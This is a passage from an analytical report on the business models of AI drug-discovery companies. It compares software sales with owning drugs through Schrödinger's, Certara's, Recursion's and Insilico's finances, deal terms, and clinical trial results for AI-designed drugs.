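Reverie moved from designing drugs for others to developing its own partly because it lacked control over partnered drugs. It had no say in whether Roche continued, and investors gave it little credit for the work. Akshay Rai of the investment firm Premji Invest and Viswa Colluru, who runs the drug developer Enveda, told BioSpace that relying heavily on partnerships can distract a company and reduce its share of the profits. Both have an interest in that view, since Premji led Enveda's latest funding round. But their view is consistent with the theory that a research company short of money will give up too many rights.

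Losing control of a drug can't explain why Reverie stopped selling software, because a software supplier never has any rights to the drugs. Owning a drug also only delays the loss of control. A small company that licenses out its drug after Phase 2 still depends on the buyer to run the last trials well, but it receives a much larger payment before giving up control.

The need for proof is harder to assess. Heifets said that taking the TYK2 drug into the clinic would be "a validation of the whole [Atomwise] platform". A single drug could show that the company could find a usable molecule of an unusual kind, but not that it could do so more often than its rivals.

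A partner's trial could provide the same evidence without the AI company paying for it. Exscientia designed DSP-1181 with a Japanese drug company, and it entered human trials in January 2020. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, calls it the first AI-designed drug to do so. The partner dropped it two years later. Relying on a partner's trial gave Exscientia years of publicity but left the decision to stop with the partner.

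The owner of a drug can charge more as soon as a trial goes well. A company that sells model access can raise its prices only if good results in its customers' trials persuade other customers to pay more, and those customers may have no reason to credit the model.

Carl Hansen, who runs AbCellera, argued for developing drugs when he told Endpoints News, "You don't get credit for academic papers." AbCellera had several hundred million dollars in the bank, mostly from royalties on a Covid-19 antibody that Eli Lilly sold. It chose to develop its own drugs even though it had enough money not to depend on what investors would fund. According to the observations set out earlier, that favours owning drugs. However, the royalties had largely dried up by 2023, so AbCellera had also just seen how uneven partnership income can be.

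Hansen also described a drawback of drug development that other founders rarely mention. Once a drug enters trials, the company is competing on clinical skill and cheap capital. Hansen said that after a company has spent $400 million on trials, investing in the platform no longer makes sense. A company that develops drugs to prove its discovery technology may therefore stop improving that technology before it has that proof. Pure model companies don't face this choice, so their models may improve faster.

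Of the four explanations, investors' shift towards drug assets best fits the timing of the changes in 2023. Small budgets and lost control fit Reverie's earlier decisions. The need for proof applies to nearly every company, but it better explains why they wanted a successful drug than why they thought they could produce one.

### Whether there were exceptions

OpenEye and Certara are exceptions to the move from software to drugs, so Gupta's claim that there were essentially none is wrong if taken literally. OpenEye sold design software from the late 1990s until Cadence bought it, and Certara sells simulation software without a drug pipeline of its own. Schrödinger did develop drugs, but it announced in late 2025 that it would stop running trials on its own, and it kept its software business.

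MIT's *Bringing AI-driven protein-design tools to biologists everywhere* describes a newer exception, OpenProtein. Its website lets biologists upload their data and design proteins with several AI models, including its own, PoET. The founders saw that many biologists lacked the programming skill and computing power to run such models themselves, which gives them a reason to pay for the service even when the models are free. OpenProtein shows that a company can keep selling tools, but it hasn't yet shown that doing so will earn investors a venture-sized return.

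Companies that rely on partnerships alone may be another exception. Scale Venture Partners names Adimab and AbCellera as rare examples, and notes that they sold services rather than software licences. AbCellera stopped relying on partnerships alone in 2023. Adimab still discovers antibodies for others and has no pipeline of its own, though it helped to start Adagio, a separate company that developed Covid-19 antibodies. Adimab is an exception to the rule that discovery companies end up with their own drugs, but its main product was a laboratory method, not an AI model.

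Gupta's claim is much closer to the truth for AI companies that raised large sums from venture investors in the 2010s. They needed far more revenue than most software suppliers earned, and nearly all the best-known ones developed drugs. Selection probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is, since a company that becomes a drug maker announces it, while a small software firm that keeps serving its customers makes no news. For example, Endpoints News reviewed the pipelines of 11 leading start-ups and counted eight programmes in human trials, but a review of pipelines tends to leave out companies that only sell software.

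### How far to trust the founders

Gupta's account is unusually frank, but its three stages overlapped. When Reverie Labs announced the Roche partnership in July 2020, it already called itself a pharmaceutical company and said it was running its own drug programmes. Disappointment with the Roche contract therefore can't have first led Reverie to develop drugs, though it may have persuaded the founders to give those drugs priority when they next raised money. Reverie described itself the same way in its February 2021 funding announcement.

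The stated motives changed as well. In 2020 Kallenbach told SynBioBeta that computation was not driving decisions at large drug companies and that better tools were needed. Five years later, Gupta emphasised how small the market for those tools was. Both could be true, but a company looking for partners and investors had good reason not to mention the small market. Gupta had less reason to make Reverie look good after it was sold, though a founder may find it easier to blame the market than the product.

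Heifets's accounts of Atomwise also differ. In an earlier interview, Y Combinator asked him whether the company had changed direction, and he said it had "expanded on the original idea". By 2023 he was presenting it as a new pharmaceutical business.

Secondhand histories can add errors. The Dead Startups archive dates Reverie's $6.6 million funding round to August 2020, but SynBioBeta's article from that month says Reverie had raised the money a couple of years earlier. The archive's quotations from Gupta are useful, but its confident explanation of why Reverie failed is much less useful.

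Founders' accounts are most reliable on details they saw directly and had no reason to exaggerate, such as the 18 months it took to sell to Roche or the $2,000 cost of a molecule. Gupta's estimate of the software market is less reliable because it rests on about a year of trying to sell one early product.

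## What company accounts and deal records show

Listed companies have to publish what they earned and spent, so their accounts are more reliable evidence than the explanations of founders, who can blame the market for a weak product. Schrödinger's accounts are the most useful because the company has tried nearly every approach. It sells software, designs molecules for partners, owns stakes in companies it helped to found and, until recently, took its own drugs into trials.

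### Schrödinger's software business

Two theoretical chemists founded Schrödinger in 1990. Its software uses physics to calculate how molecules will behave, such as how tightly a possible drug will bind to its target, and increasingly combines those calculations with AI. Chemists use the predictions to decide which molecules to make. The 20 largest drug companies are all customers, according to *Schrödinger*, an early 2025 article by Hunterbrook Media, whose sister fund owned Schrödinger shares. These companies evidently buy from Schrödinger even though it also develops drugs, which might have put them off.

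In February, Schrödinger (2026) reported its results for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $208 million | $256 million |
| Software revenue | $180 million | $200 million |
| Drug discovery revenue | $27 million | $56 million |
| Annual contract value | $191 million | $198 million |
| Software gross margin | 80% | 74% |
| Operating expenses | $341 million | $310 million |
| Net loss | $187 million | $103 million |

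Annual contract value is what the company's software contracts are worth per year, with the price of a multi-year contract divided by its length. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the software. The finance chief blamed the fall in gross margin on the cost of grant-funded research, which the company counted as software at the time.

Schrödinger's existing customers rarely leave. In 2025, cancellations and cutbacks removed only $4 of every $100 that commercial customers were paying in 2024. Increases from other existing customers only just made up for that loss, whereas existing customers' spending had grown by 13% in 2024. Schrödinger attributed the slowdown to tight budgets at drug and biotech companies (*SDGR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026).

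Schrödinger gets just over half of its annual contract value from the 27 commercial customers that each pay more than $1 million a year. They pay $3.9 million on average. The 20 largest drug companies pay about $4 million each, which is less than the $5 million or so a year that Pfizer agreed to pay for Incyte's gene data in the 1990s, even before inflation. Two of Schrödinger's biggest customers dropped out of the count in 2025 because larger drug companies bought them, but Schrödinger kept most of the business.

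It is hard to tell whether Schrödinger's software makes a profit, because the company's published results don't separate research and development spending on software from spending on drugs. In the first nine months of 2025, the two together came to $132 million, slightly more than the software revenue of $130 million.

If Schrödinger had sold only software in 2025, it would have had to cut its combined research and administration budget by roughly 60% to break even. Its software brought in about $148 million after direct costs. Sales and marketing cost about $41 million, if the last quarter was like the first three. That left about $107 million for research and administration, which actually cost about $269 million. Drug work may account for 60% of that spending, but a software company that cuts its own research too deeply risks losing customers to free models.

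### Results in 2026

Schrödinger's software revenue fell by 16% in the first half of 2026, mainly because the company is changing how it delivers software, which affects when it records revenue. It is moving customers from software on their own computers to a version it hosts. For a three-year contract worth $3 million, Schrödinger would record most of the revenue at once if the customer ran the software, but $1 million a year if Schrödinger hosted it. Annual contract value would be $1 million in both cases, so it is a better guide to demand than revenue during the change.

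By that measure, the business is growing again. In August, Schrödinger (2026) reported annual contract value of $208 million over the previous four quarters, and it expects $218 million to $228 million for 2026. About $12 million of the $208 million came from grants, not software customers. The company also charges by how many calculations customers run, so it should earn more if AI agents start running large numbers of them. It launched its own agent, Bunsen, in the summer, and Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to use it.

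The latest figures are for the third quarter, when Schrodinger had revenue of $64.5 million, up 19% from a year earlier, and lost 50 cents a share, or roughly $37 million (Rich, 2026, *60,036 Shares of Schrodinger, Inc. $SDGR Bought by Calamos Advisors LLC*).

Schrödinger aims to reach positive adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay, by the end of 2028. It plans for annual contract value to grow 10–15% a year, with software gross margins in the high 70s and about $50 million a year from drug discovery. If it hits the middle of those targets and its costs stay at their level in the first half of 2026, it will still fall more than $50 million short in 2028. The plan therefore depends on further cost cuts or faster growth.

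Woody Sherman, a former Schrödinger scientist, told Hunterbrook Media that investors had a reasonable question about such good tools: "why aren't they making more software revenues?" Part of the answer may be that, as Sherman said, customers might as well make the molecules if the calculations become too expensive. Making a molecule cost Reverie about $2,000, which keeps the price anyone can charge for a prediction fairly low. Sellers can charge more for a prediction that replaces a slower or more expensive experiment, such as a toxicity study in animals.

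Schrödinger's market value was $2.46 billion in November 2026. That is more than the $1.4 billion sale the imaginary venture fund needed, but the company took over 30 years to reach it, and the figure includes its interests in drugs. An analyst at ARK, one of its largest shareholders, suggested in early 2025 that software might be worth half of the company, drug discovery 30% and materials science 20%. On that split, the software would now be worth about $1.2 billion.

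Investors who bought shares at $17 in the 2020 stock market listing had roughly doubled their money by November 2026. In between, the price rose to $110 within about a year of the listing and fell below $11 in the past 12 months.

### Why Schrödinger stopped running its own trials

At the start of 2025, Schrödinger had three of its own cancer drugs in Phase 1. One of them, SGR-2921, was for patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. In August, the company stopped developing it after two patients died and it concluded that the drug had contributed to their deaths (Schrödinger, 2025). The drug had shown some early activity against the cancer, but Schrödinger had planned to combine it with other treatments and thought this would now be difficult.

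In November, Schrödinger (2025) announced that it would finish the Phase 1 trials of its other two drugs and take no more into trials on its own. It expected this and earlier cost cuts to save about $70 million. Ramy Farid, the chief executive, said the company could still create value by licensing drugs, starting new companies and working with partners. The company didn't give the deaths as a reason in the announcement, though they may have made running trials less attractive.

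The savings have been slow to appear. In the first half of 2026, Schrödinger's operating expenses ran at about $305 million a year, $37 million below 2024. Some of that spending went to completing the two remaining trials, so costs may fall further. Trials were a large expense, but they were not the only reason the company lost money. The full $70 million in savings would have covered less than half of its 2025 operating loss, which was about $168 million before gains on its investments.

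Schrödinger had about $400 million and plenty of software customers, and it decided that trials were a poor use of its money, the opposite of what Atomwise and AbCellera did. Its decision counts against the earlier observation, made in favour of owning drugs, that companies with enough money to choose freely still keep their molecules. But Schrödinger's choice was not entirely free, because $400 million would have covered less than two and a half years of losses at the 2025 rate.

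The company still designs drugs and has an interest in more than 25 programmes, including those of its partners, so it has not become a pure model company either. It wants others to pay for the trials, which is the right strategy under Gans and Stern's theory for a company whose customers are better at running them.

The two remaining drugs will test how well that works. In May, Schrödinger (2026) reported that tumours had shrunk or stopped growing in 65% of evaluable patients on the higher doses of SGR-3515. SGR-1505 had produced a response in every patient with one rare blood cancer. The company was still looking for partners for both drugs after Phase 1. A drug's value usually rises steeply after a successful Phase 2 trial, so by selling earlier the company may have to accept a modest price.

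### What Schrödinger earned from a $4 billion drug

Schrödinger's largest success so far came from a drug owned by Nimbus Therapeutics, a company it co-founded. Schrödinger also took a stake in Nimbus's drugs. Together they designed zasocitinib, a pill that blocks TYK2, a protein Atomwise later chose as its own target. In 2023 Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion, plus further payments if it sells well.

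Schrödinger received $111 million, or 2.8% of the $4 billion. That was a very good return for a software supplier. A customer paying $3.9 million a year, the average for Schrödinger's larger accounts, would take 28 years to pay as much. But the full $4 billion equaled 20 years of Schrödinger's software revenue at the 2025 level.

Schrödinger shared in the drug's value because it held a stake in Nimbus. If Nimbus had been an ordinary software customer, Schrödinger would have received its usual licence fees and nothing from the sale. But the sale does not show that the software created most of the $4 billion or that Schrödinger was cheated. Nimbus's investors paid for the development work and would have lost their money if the drug had failed. Takeda also paid for evidence from patients, which no software could have supplied.

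Zasocitinib has done well since then. In a Phase 2b trial in psoriatic arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, significantly more patients on the drug than on placebo had at least a 20% improvement after 12 weeks. In December 2025 Takeda announced positive Phase 3 results in psoriasis. It planned to apply for US approval in 2026 and expected to launch the drug in 2027. Schrödinger could receive up to about $100 million more if sales reach certain levels.

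Two other companies with Schrödinger-designed drugs have also been sold for billions of dollars, both to Eli Lilly.

| Sale | Price | Schrödinger's proceeds from its stake | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimbus's TYK2 drug, 2023 | $4 billion, plus sales milestones | $111 million | 2.8% |
| Morphic, 2024 | $3.2 billion | $47.6 million | 1.5% |
| Ajax, 2026 | Up to $2.3 billion | About $47 million so far | 2.0% of the maximum |

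The Ajax figure is an estimate. Schrödinger collected $46.6 million from selling stakes in the quarter when the deal closed, and most or all of that probably came from Ajax. Schrödinger also earned a $10 million milestone payment under its research contract with Ajax.

Schrödinger kept a royalty on one of Morphic's drugs, a pill meant to work the same way as the injected bowel disease drug Entyvio. The investment bank Jefferies valued that royalty at $120 million, more than twice what Schrödinger got for its Morphic shares. But the royalty will pay nothing unless the drug reaches the market.

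These stakes began as a way to win customers. Schrödinger offered deals for shares and milestone payments so that small companies could afford its technology. Unlike an ordinary software licence, this approach gives a toolmaker part of the value of a successful drug, and the toolmaker doesn't have to pay for trials.

However, the income is very uneven. The Motley Fool reports that Schrödinger had realised $750 million from its drug discovery work since 2020. Nimbus, Morphic and a single payment from Novartis made up about two-fifths of that. Between January 2025 and September 2026, Schrödinger made a profit in only two of seven quarters, both times only because its stakes had risen in value. A start-up with no software revenue might run out of money before any of its stakes paid off.

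Combining software and drug businesses may also put investors off. Cony D'Cruz, formerly Schrödinger's chief business officer, told Hunterbrook Media that the company's two businesses would be worth more apart. Farid disagreed, arguing that the company learns from using its own software on real drugs and that software income spares it from raising money every two years. But he conceded that investors might give the drug business a negative value until it had clinical data.

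### Certara, Recursion and Insilico

Certara is closer to a business that only sells tools, though about half of its revenue comes from services. Its best-known simulation software helps companies choose doses and plan trials, so most of its customers are past the discovery stage.

Certara's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $48.8 million from software and $46.1 million from services (Rich, 2026, *Certara Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Over the previous 12 months, its customers signed software contracts worth $202 million, close to Schrödinger's annual contract value.

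The two companies' software businesses are thus similar in size, but Certara is much closer to breaking even. It lost $3.6 million in the quarter and had an adjusted EBITDA margin of 31.8%. The adjusted figure overstates its profitability because it leaves out interest on a loan of about $293 million, among other costs. But Certara has no drug pipeline to pay for, and it would probably make a profit if it had less debt.

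Certara may also have an easier product to sell. Choosing a better dose can save a company from repeating a trial that costs tens of millions of dollars, whereas a better prediction about one molecule may save $2,000. Certara easily meets the modest definition of success, a business that roughly covers its costs. It is less convincing as a venture investment because it expects revenue to grow by only 2–3% in 2026.

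Recursion, at the other extreme, earns nearly all of its revenue from discovery partnerships and spends heavily on its own drugs and technology. In the first nine months of 2025, it had revenue of about $39 million, spent about $380 million on research and development, and lost about $537 million. Some of that loss came from absorbing Exscientia. Over the same period, Schrödinger lost $136 million on revenue of $169 million.

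Insilico Medicine, which listed in Hong Kong in December 2025, sells software and develops drugs, and its lead drug has had encouraging results in patients. In 2024, more than 90% of its $85.8 million revenue came from designing, developing and licensing drugs, and most of the rest came from software. Licensing a single drug can bring in a large sum. In 2023, the drug company Exelixis agreed to pay Insilico $80 million upfront for one cancer drug candidate, almost as much as Insilico's 2024 revenue.

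| Company | Period | Revenue | Main source of revenue | Net loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certara | Third quarter of 2026 | $95 million | Software and services | $4 million | 4 cents |
| Schrödinger | 2025 | $256 million | Software | $103 million | 40 cents |
| Insilico | 2024 | $86 million | Drug licences and partnerships | $17 million | 20 cents |
| Recursion | January to September 2025 | $39 million | Partnerships | $537 million | About $14 |

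Drug licensing is riskier than it looks from Insilico's 20-cent figure. The company's revenue fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, to $27.5 million, because it had fewer large payments to record. Schrödinger's software revenue is much steadier.

Losses are also a poor way to judge a company that owns drugs. Accounting rules generally make it record the cost of a trial as it spends the money, but it can't record the value of a promising drug until somebody buys the drug. A drug that eventually sells for $4 billion, as Nimbus's did, may therefore appear in the accounts mainly as a cost until then. Recursion's losses show how much money it needs to reach such a sale, but not whether it will reach one.

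### How much of a partnership's headline value arrives

In January 2022, Sanofi and Exscientia announced one of the largest partnerships in AI drug discovery. Sanofi would pay $100 million upfront, up to $5.2 billion in milestones for as many as 15 drug candidates, and royalties on sales. The upfront payment was 1.9% of the $5.3 billion headline value, about half the median share that Goodwin found for early-stage deals.

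If Exscientia delivered all 15 candidates at once, and each had the 7% average chance of approval used in the earlier example, the most likely outcome would be one approval, but there would be a 33% chance that none reached the market. The companies didn't publish a full payment schedule, so the calculation uses Goodwin's typical split, in which about a third of milestone money depends on development and two-thirds on sales.

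| | Maximum | Expected payment | Value today at 13% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Development milestones | $1.8 billion | $210 million | $95 million |
| Sales milestones | $3.4 billion | $120 million | $20 million |
| Total before royalties | $5.3 billion | $430 million | $215 million |

On these assumptions, the milestone payments of up to $5.2 billion have a present value of about $115 million, not much more than the upfront payment. Designing 15 candidates at the $13.5 million average in *DrugGym* would cost about $200 million. Exscientia could therefore expect roughly to break even before royalties, and nearly all of its profit would depend on a drug reaching the market. It would do better if its models made design much cheaper than average. The real value of the milestones is lower, because Exscientia could not have delivered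 15 candidates at once.

Recursion, which now has the contract, announced in 2025 that it had reached a fourth milestone, worth $7 million, or about 0.13% of the $5.2 billion.

More established suppliers can get better terms. Schrödinger (2024) announced in November that Novartis would pay it $150 million upfront and up to $2.3 billion in milestones for work on several targets. The upfront payment was 6.1% of the deal's potential value, three times Exscientia's share. Novartis also signed a three-year agreement to expand its use of Schrödinger's software. Schrödinger had other income and a long record of useful work, so it could refuse a poor offer, as theory predicts for a research company with money.

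A deal from January 2026 was closer to the median. Insilico and the French drug company Servier agreed to work on cancer drugs in a partnership with a headline value of $888 million. Insilico could receive up to $32 million of that, or 3.6%, in upfront and near-term research payments, some of which depended on work it had yet to do.

The Ajax sale suggests that buyers pay a larger share of a deal's value upfront once a drug has reached patients. Ajax's main drug was in Phase 1 when Lilly agreed to buy the company for up to $2.3 billion. Schrödinger owned 5.8% of Ajax at the end of 2025. If the $46.6 million it collected was its share of the first payment, Lilly paid roughly $800 million upfront, or about 35% of the maximum price. The real share could be somewhat higher or lower, because some shareholders may have had a right to be paid before others, but it is still far above the 2–6% typical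 of the partnerships.

No public database records how much of the headline value of AI partnerships companies eventually receive, but Schrödinger's figures allow a rough comparison with acquisitions, where buyers paid 22% of the milestones that had come due. By early 2026, Schrödinger had received more than $650 million from drug discovery since 2020 and could still earn almost $5 billion in milestones, so it had collected about 12% of the combined total.

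That 12% probably overstates the share of potential milestone payments that is actually paid. The $650 million includes upfront payments and the proceeds of the Nimbus and Morphic sales, while the $5 billion leaves out milestones from programmes that partners have already dropped. But many of the remaining programmes are too young to have reached their largest payments.

Reported revenue can also mislead people about how a partnership is going. A company usually records an upfront payment as revenue gradually, as it does the work. If the partner cancels a programme, no work remains, and the company records the rest of the payment at once. Schrödinger's drug discovery revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, partly because one programme had ended, but an outsider who saw only the revenue might have taken the increase as a sign of success.

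Cash flow can be just as misleading. Schrödinger reported a loss of $136 million for the first nine months of 2025, but its operations brought in $30 million in cash because customers and partners paid more than $200 million they had owed since the previous year. In the first half of 2026, without such large payments to collect, its operations used $49 million.

### What the accounts leave out

A company that uses its own model to design its own drugs records the cost of the model but no income from it. In the earlier example, raising the chance of passing Phase 2 from 30% to 40% added $16 million to the value of each new candidate. A drug company's private model that did this for ten candidates would create $160 million of value but no immediate revenue. Any benefit would appear years later in drug sales, which also depend on the work of chemists, doctors and sales staff.

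It is hard to use company accounts to compare selling a model with keeping it. Schrödinger's software revenue shows what customers will pay for its tools, but not how much the tools are worth to them. They could be worth only slightly more than their price, which would leave Schrödinger little room to charge more, or many times more, which would mean it is charging too little or can't persuade buyers of the benefit. The accounts also can't confirm or refute Farid's argument that drug work improves the software.

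Many deals are also partly secret. Schrödinger gave no sums when it announced a partnership with the Chinese drug company Simcere in 2026, which includes milestone payments and royalties, or when it announced the agreement with Bristol Myers Squibb to use Bunsen. Companies are more likely to publish a number when it is large, so the deals that outsiders can study probably have higher headline values than most.

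Isomorphic Labs, Chai Discovery and most of the other newer model companies are private and publish no full accounts, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Outsiders can't see their renewal rates, computing costs or the discounts they give to win well-known customers. The companies with the best public records mostly started long before the current generation of AI models. The accounts of Schrödinger and Certara show that drug companies will pay for useful software for decades, but they can't show how a model's price changes when a free one of similar quality appears a few months later.

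## What clinical results show so far

A good Phase 2 result is close to being the product that an AI company with its own drug pipeline sells. Clinical results also matter to a company that only sells models, because it could best justify a high price by showing that drugs designed with its model pass trials more often than other drugs.

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest was zasocitinib, which Takeda bought from Nimbus, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus used physics simulations alongside machine learning. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials.

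### Success rates by phase

The most frequently quoted figures come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today*. They examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI ("AI-native" companies) and found 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. Their definition of "AI-discovered" was broad. According to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary of the study, it covered molecules whose target AI had found; small molecules, larger biological drugs and vaccines that AI had helped to discover; and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease.

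Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* that 21 of the 24 molecules that had finished Phase 1 succeeded. That is 88%, far above the usual rate, and luck is a poor explanation for it. If each drug had a 60% chance of passing, roughly what Sertkaya and colleagues found for all drugs, at least 21 of the 24 would pass only 0.4% of the time. At the 70% that AIAIAI.FYI takes from the FDA's general guide to trials, it would happen 4% of the time.

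Phase 2 results were much less impressive, with four successes in ten trials. Whether 40% is good depends on which average it is compared with. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls it consistent with a historical average of about 40%. The data firm PitchBook used an industry average of 29% and treated the same 40% as an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Chancellor's more recent figure of 28% is close to PitchBook's. But ten trials are too few to show whether AI drugs do better than average. Ten average drugs, each with a 30% chance of success, would produce four or more successes 35% of the time, and the AI drugs' true success rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%.

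IQVIA's 2026 analysis has a better comparison group. It compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of similar size, and counted programmes as AI-enabled only if IQVIA had verified their use of AI. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, which Roland describes as a substantial advantage. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had gone through Phase 3 to analyse. Roland says the AI-enabled group was relatively small but doesn't give its size, so outsiders can't check how much of the result might be due to chance.

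The Phase 2 result is more encouraging than it may seem, because if AI companies were just getting weak drugs through Phase 1, more of those drugs should fail in Phase 2, and Roland found no sign of that. A real improvement in Phase 1 would also be valuable. In the earlier example, raising the Phase 1 success rate from 54% to 75% and changing nothing else would add about $17 million to the value of a newly chosen candidate, slightly more than raising the Phase 2 rate from 30% to 40% would add.

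The newest count is larger but doesn't include success rates. Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 drugs from 63 companies in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 abstract for a cancer conference. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), 60 of these drugs had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2, though a drug can complete a trial without meeting its goals.

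| Count | Sample | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 75 molecules from AI-native companies | 21 of 24 passed | 4 of 10 passed | Historical industry averages |
| Roland, 2026 | Verified AI-enabled programmes at small companies | 75% passed | Level with peers | Other programmes at similar companies |
| Haque and Sai-Palm, 2026 | 117 drugs from 63 companies | 60 completed | 8 completed | None |

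Counts of AI drugs in clinical trials are inconsistent. Jayatunga and colleagues counted ten Phase 2 results in 2024, yet Haque and Sai-Palm found only eight completed Phase 2 programmes two years later. Another tracker, cited by IntuitionLabs, listed roughly two dozen AI-designed drugs in trials in late 2023, while Jayatunga and colleagues counted 67 still in trials that year. These gaps are too large to be counting errors, so the counts must rest on different definitions of an AI drug.

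### Other reasons for the high Phase 1 rate

AI companies may have chosen easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and on kinds of chemistry less likely to cause safety problems. If other companies have already given people drugs against the same target, a newcomer knows that blocking it is reasonably safe.

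Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of drugs against familiar targets pass Phase 1, 45% of drugs against new targets do, and AI changes neither rate. If 80% of AI companies' drugs have familiar targets, 65% of their drugs will pass overall. If only 40% of other companies' drugs have familiar targets, 55% will pass. The AI companies would appear to have a ten-point advantage without having designed better molecules. Matching companies by size, as IQVIA did, doesn't correct for this difference in targets.

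Failures missing from the data are another possible explanation. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, much of the 2024 study's data came from the companies and not from independent registries. A private company has little reason to announce that it has dropped a drug. If the study had missed six Phase 1 failures, the true record would be 21 successes in 30, or 70%.

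Some apparent failures also have little to do with the molecule. DSP-1181, designed by Exscientia, had a favourable safety profile in Phase 1, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but Exscientia's partner still dropped it. In October 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb dropped another Exscientia-designed drug, EXS4318, as part of a cost-cutting programme. A start-up with a single drug, by contrast, has strong reasons to begin Phase 2 even if the Phase 1 data are mediocre. Comparing companies of similar size should reduce the effect of this incentive, which is one reason to trust IQVIA's 75% more than the earlier 88%.

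After these allowances, some improvement in Phase 1 seems more likely than not, as we would expect from models that predict ADMET properties. But that doesn't guarantee that any one drug will be safe, as the deaths in Schrödinger's SGR-2921 trial showed.

### Insilico's lung drug

Rentosertib is the strongest single case for AI drug discovery because Insilico used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico's software identified TNIK, a protein that helps activate the cells that form scar tissue, and generated molecules to block it.

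Insilico tested rentosertib in 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The company randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and they could stay on their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says the trial mainly tested safety and that patients tolerated the drug, but it lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

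Insilico also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after breathing in fully, which falls as the disease gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group that took 60 mg once a day, the highest single dose. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL, as *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports.

A difference of almost 120 mL is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. One patient who gained an extra 500 mL for reasons unrelated to the drug would have raised the group's average by about 28 mL. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. In July 2026 Insilico registered a Phase 3 trial that will treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks, which should be a much better test.

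The *Nature Medicine* paper that reported the results in June 2025 noted that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. Insilico also sells software, so rentosertib helps it promote its models.

### Recursion, Verge and BenevolentAI

Recursion once aimed to discover 100 clinical-stage drug candidates in its first ten years. After roughly ten years it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*.

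One of them, REC-994, was for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease that causes clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. That looked promising, but Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reported that the drug was safe but there was little evidence that it worked. Recursion dropped it in May 2025 along with two other drugs, and its shares fell almost 17% on the next trading day. The company first sold shares to the public at $18, and Bell noted that they were worth just under $4 in October 2026.

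Recursion's most advanced remaining drug, REC-4881, has done better. It is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which hundreds or thousands of precancerous growths, called polyps, form in the bowel. Bilodeau (2026) reports in the PharmaVoice article *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug reduced patients' polyps by a median of 43% over three months. By week 25 the reduction had reached 53%, even though patients had stopped taking the drug 12 weeks earlier. These figures come without a placebo comparison, and the trial should finish in 2027.

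Recursion licensed REC-4881 from Takeda rather than designing it. Recursion's AI had suggested that blocking the drug's target could treat the disease. If the drug succeeds, it will be good evidence for using AI to match drugs with diseases, but no evidence for using AI to design molecules.

Verge Genomics used AI to look for new ways to treat amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It tested its candidate drug, VRG50635, in a Phase 1b trial, an early patient trial that can also show signs of benefit. Verge hoped the drug would lower blood levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. The levels rose instead, and the drug missed its main efficacy goal.

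Verge then moved from developing drugs to partnerships based on its AI platform, according to IntuitionLabs. Atomwise and AbCellera did the reverse in 2023. A company whose trial fails can be left without a valuable drug but still have a platform to offer others, although the failure may make customers harder to find.

BenevolentAI's eczema cream also showed no convincing effect on itching or inflammation in a Phase 2a trial that treated 91 adults for 28 days, though the trial met its safety goal. Because Verge's and BenevolentAI's drugs both failed on efficacy, the results are stronger evidence against the companies' choice of target than against their molecules. Many conventional drugs have also failed to treat ALS, so Verge's failure is only weak evidence against its method.

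### Generate and Iambic

Generate:Biomedicines has taken an AI-engineered drug further than any of these companies. The drug, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that blocks TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. Generate started the first of two Phase 3 trials in December 2025, and the two trials will enrol about 1,600 patients in total.

An approved asthma drug already works by blocking TSLP, so Generate is taking little risk on the biology. It hopes patients will need its own drug, GB-0895, less often. In a Phase 1 trial with 96 patients, GB-0895 had a half-life of about 89 days, so about a quarter of a dose would remain in the body after six months. If patients and doctors prefer fewer injections, a longer-lasting drug could be worth a great deal even though its target is old.

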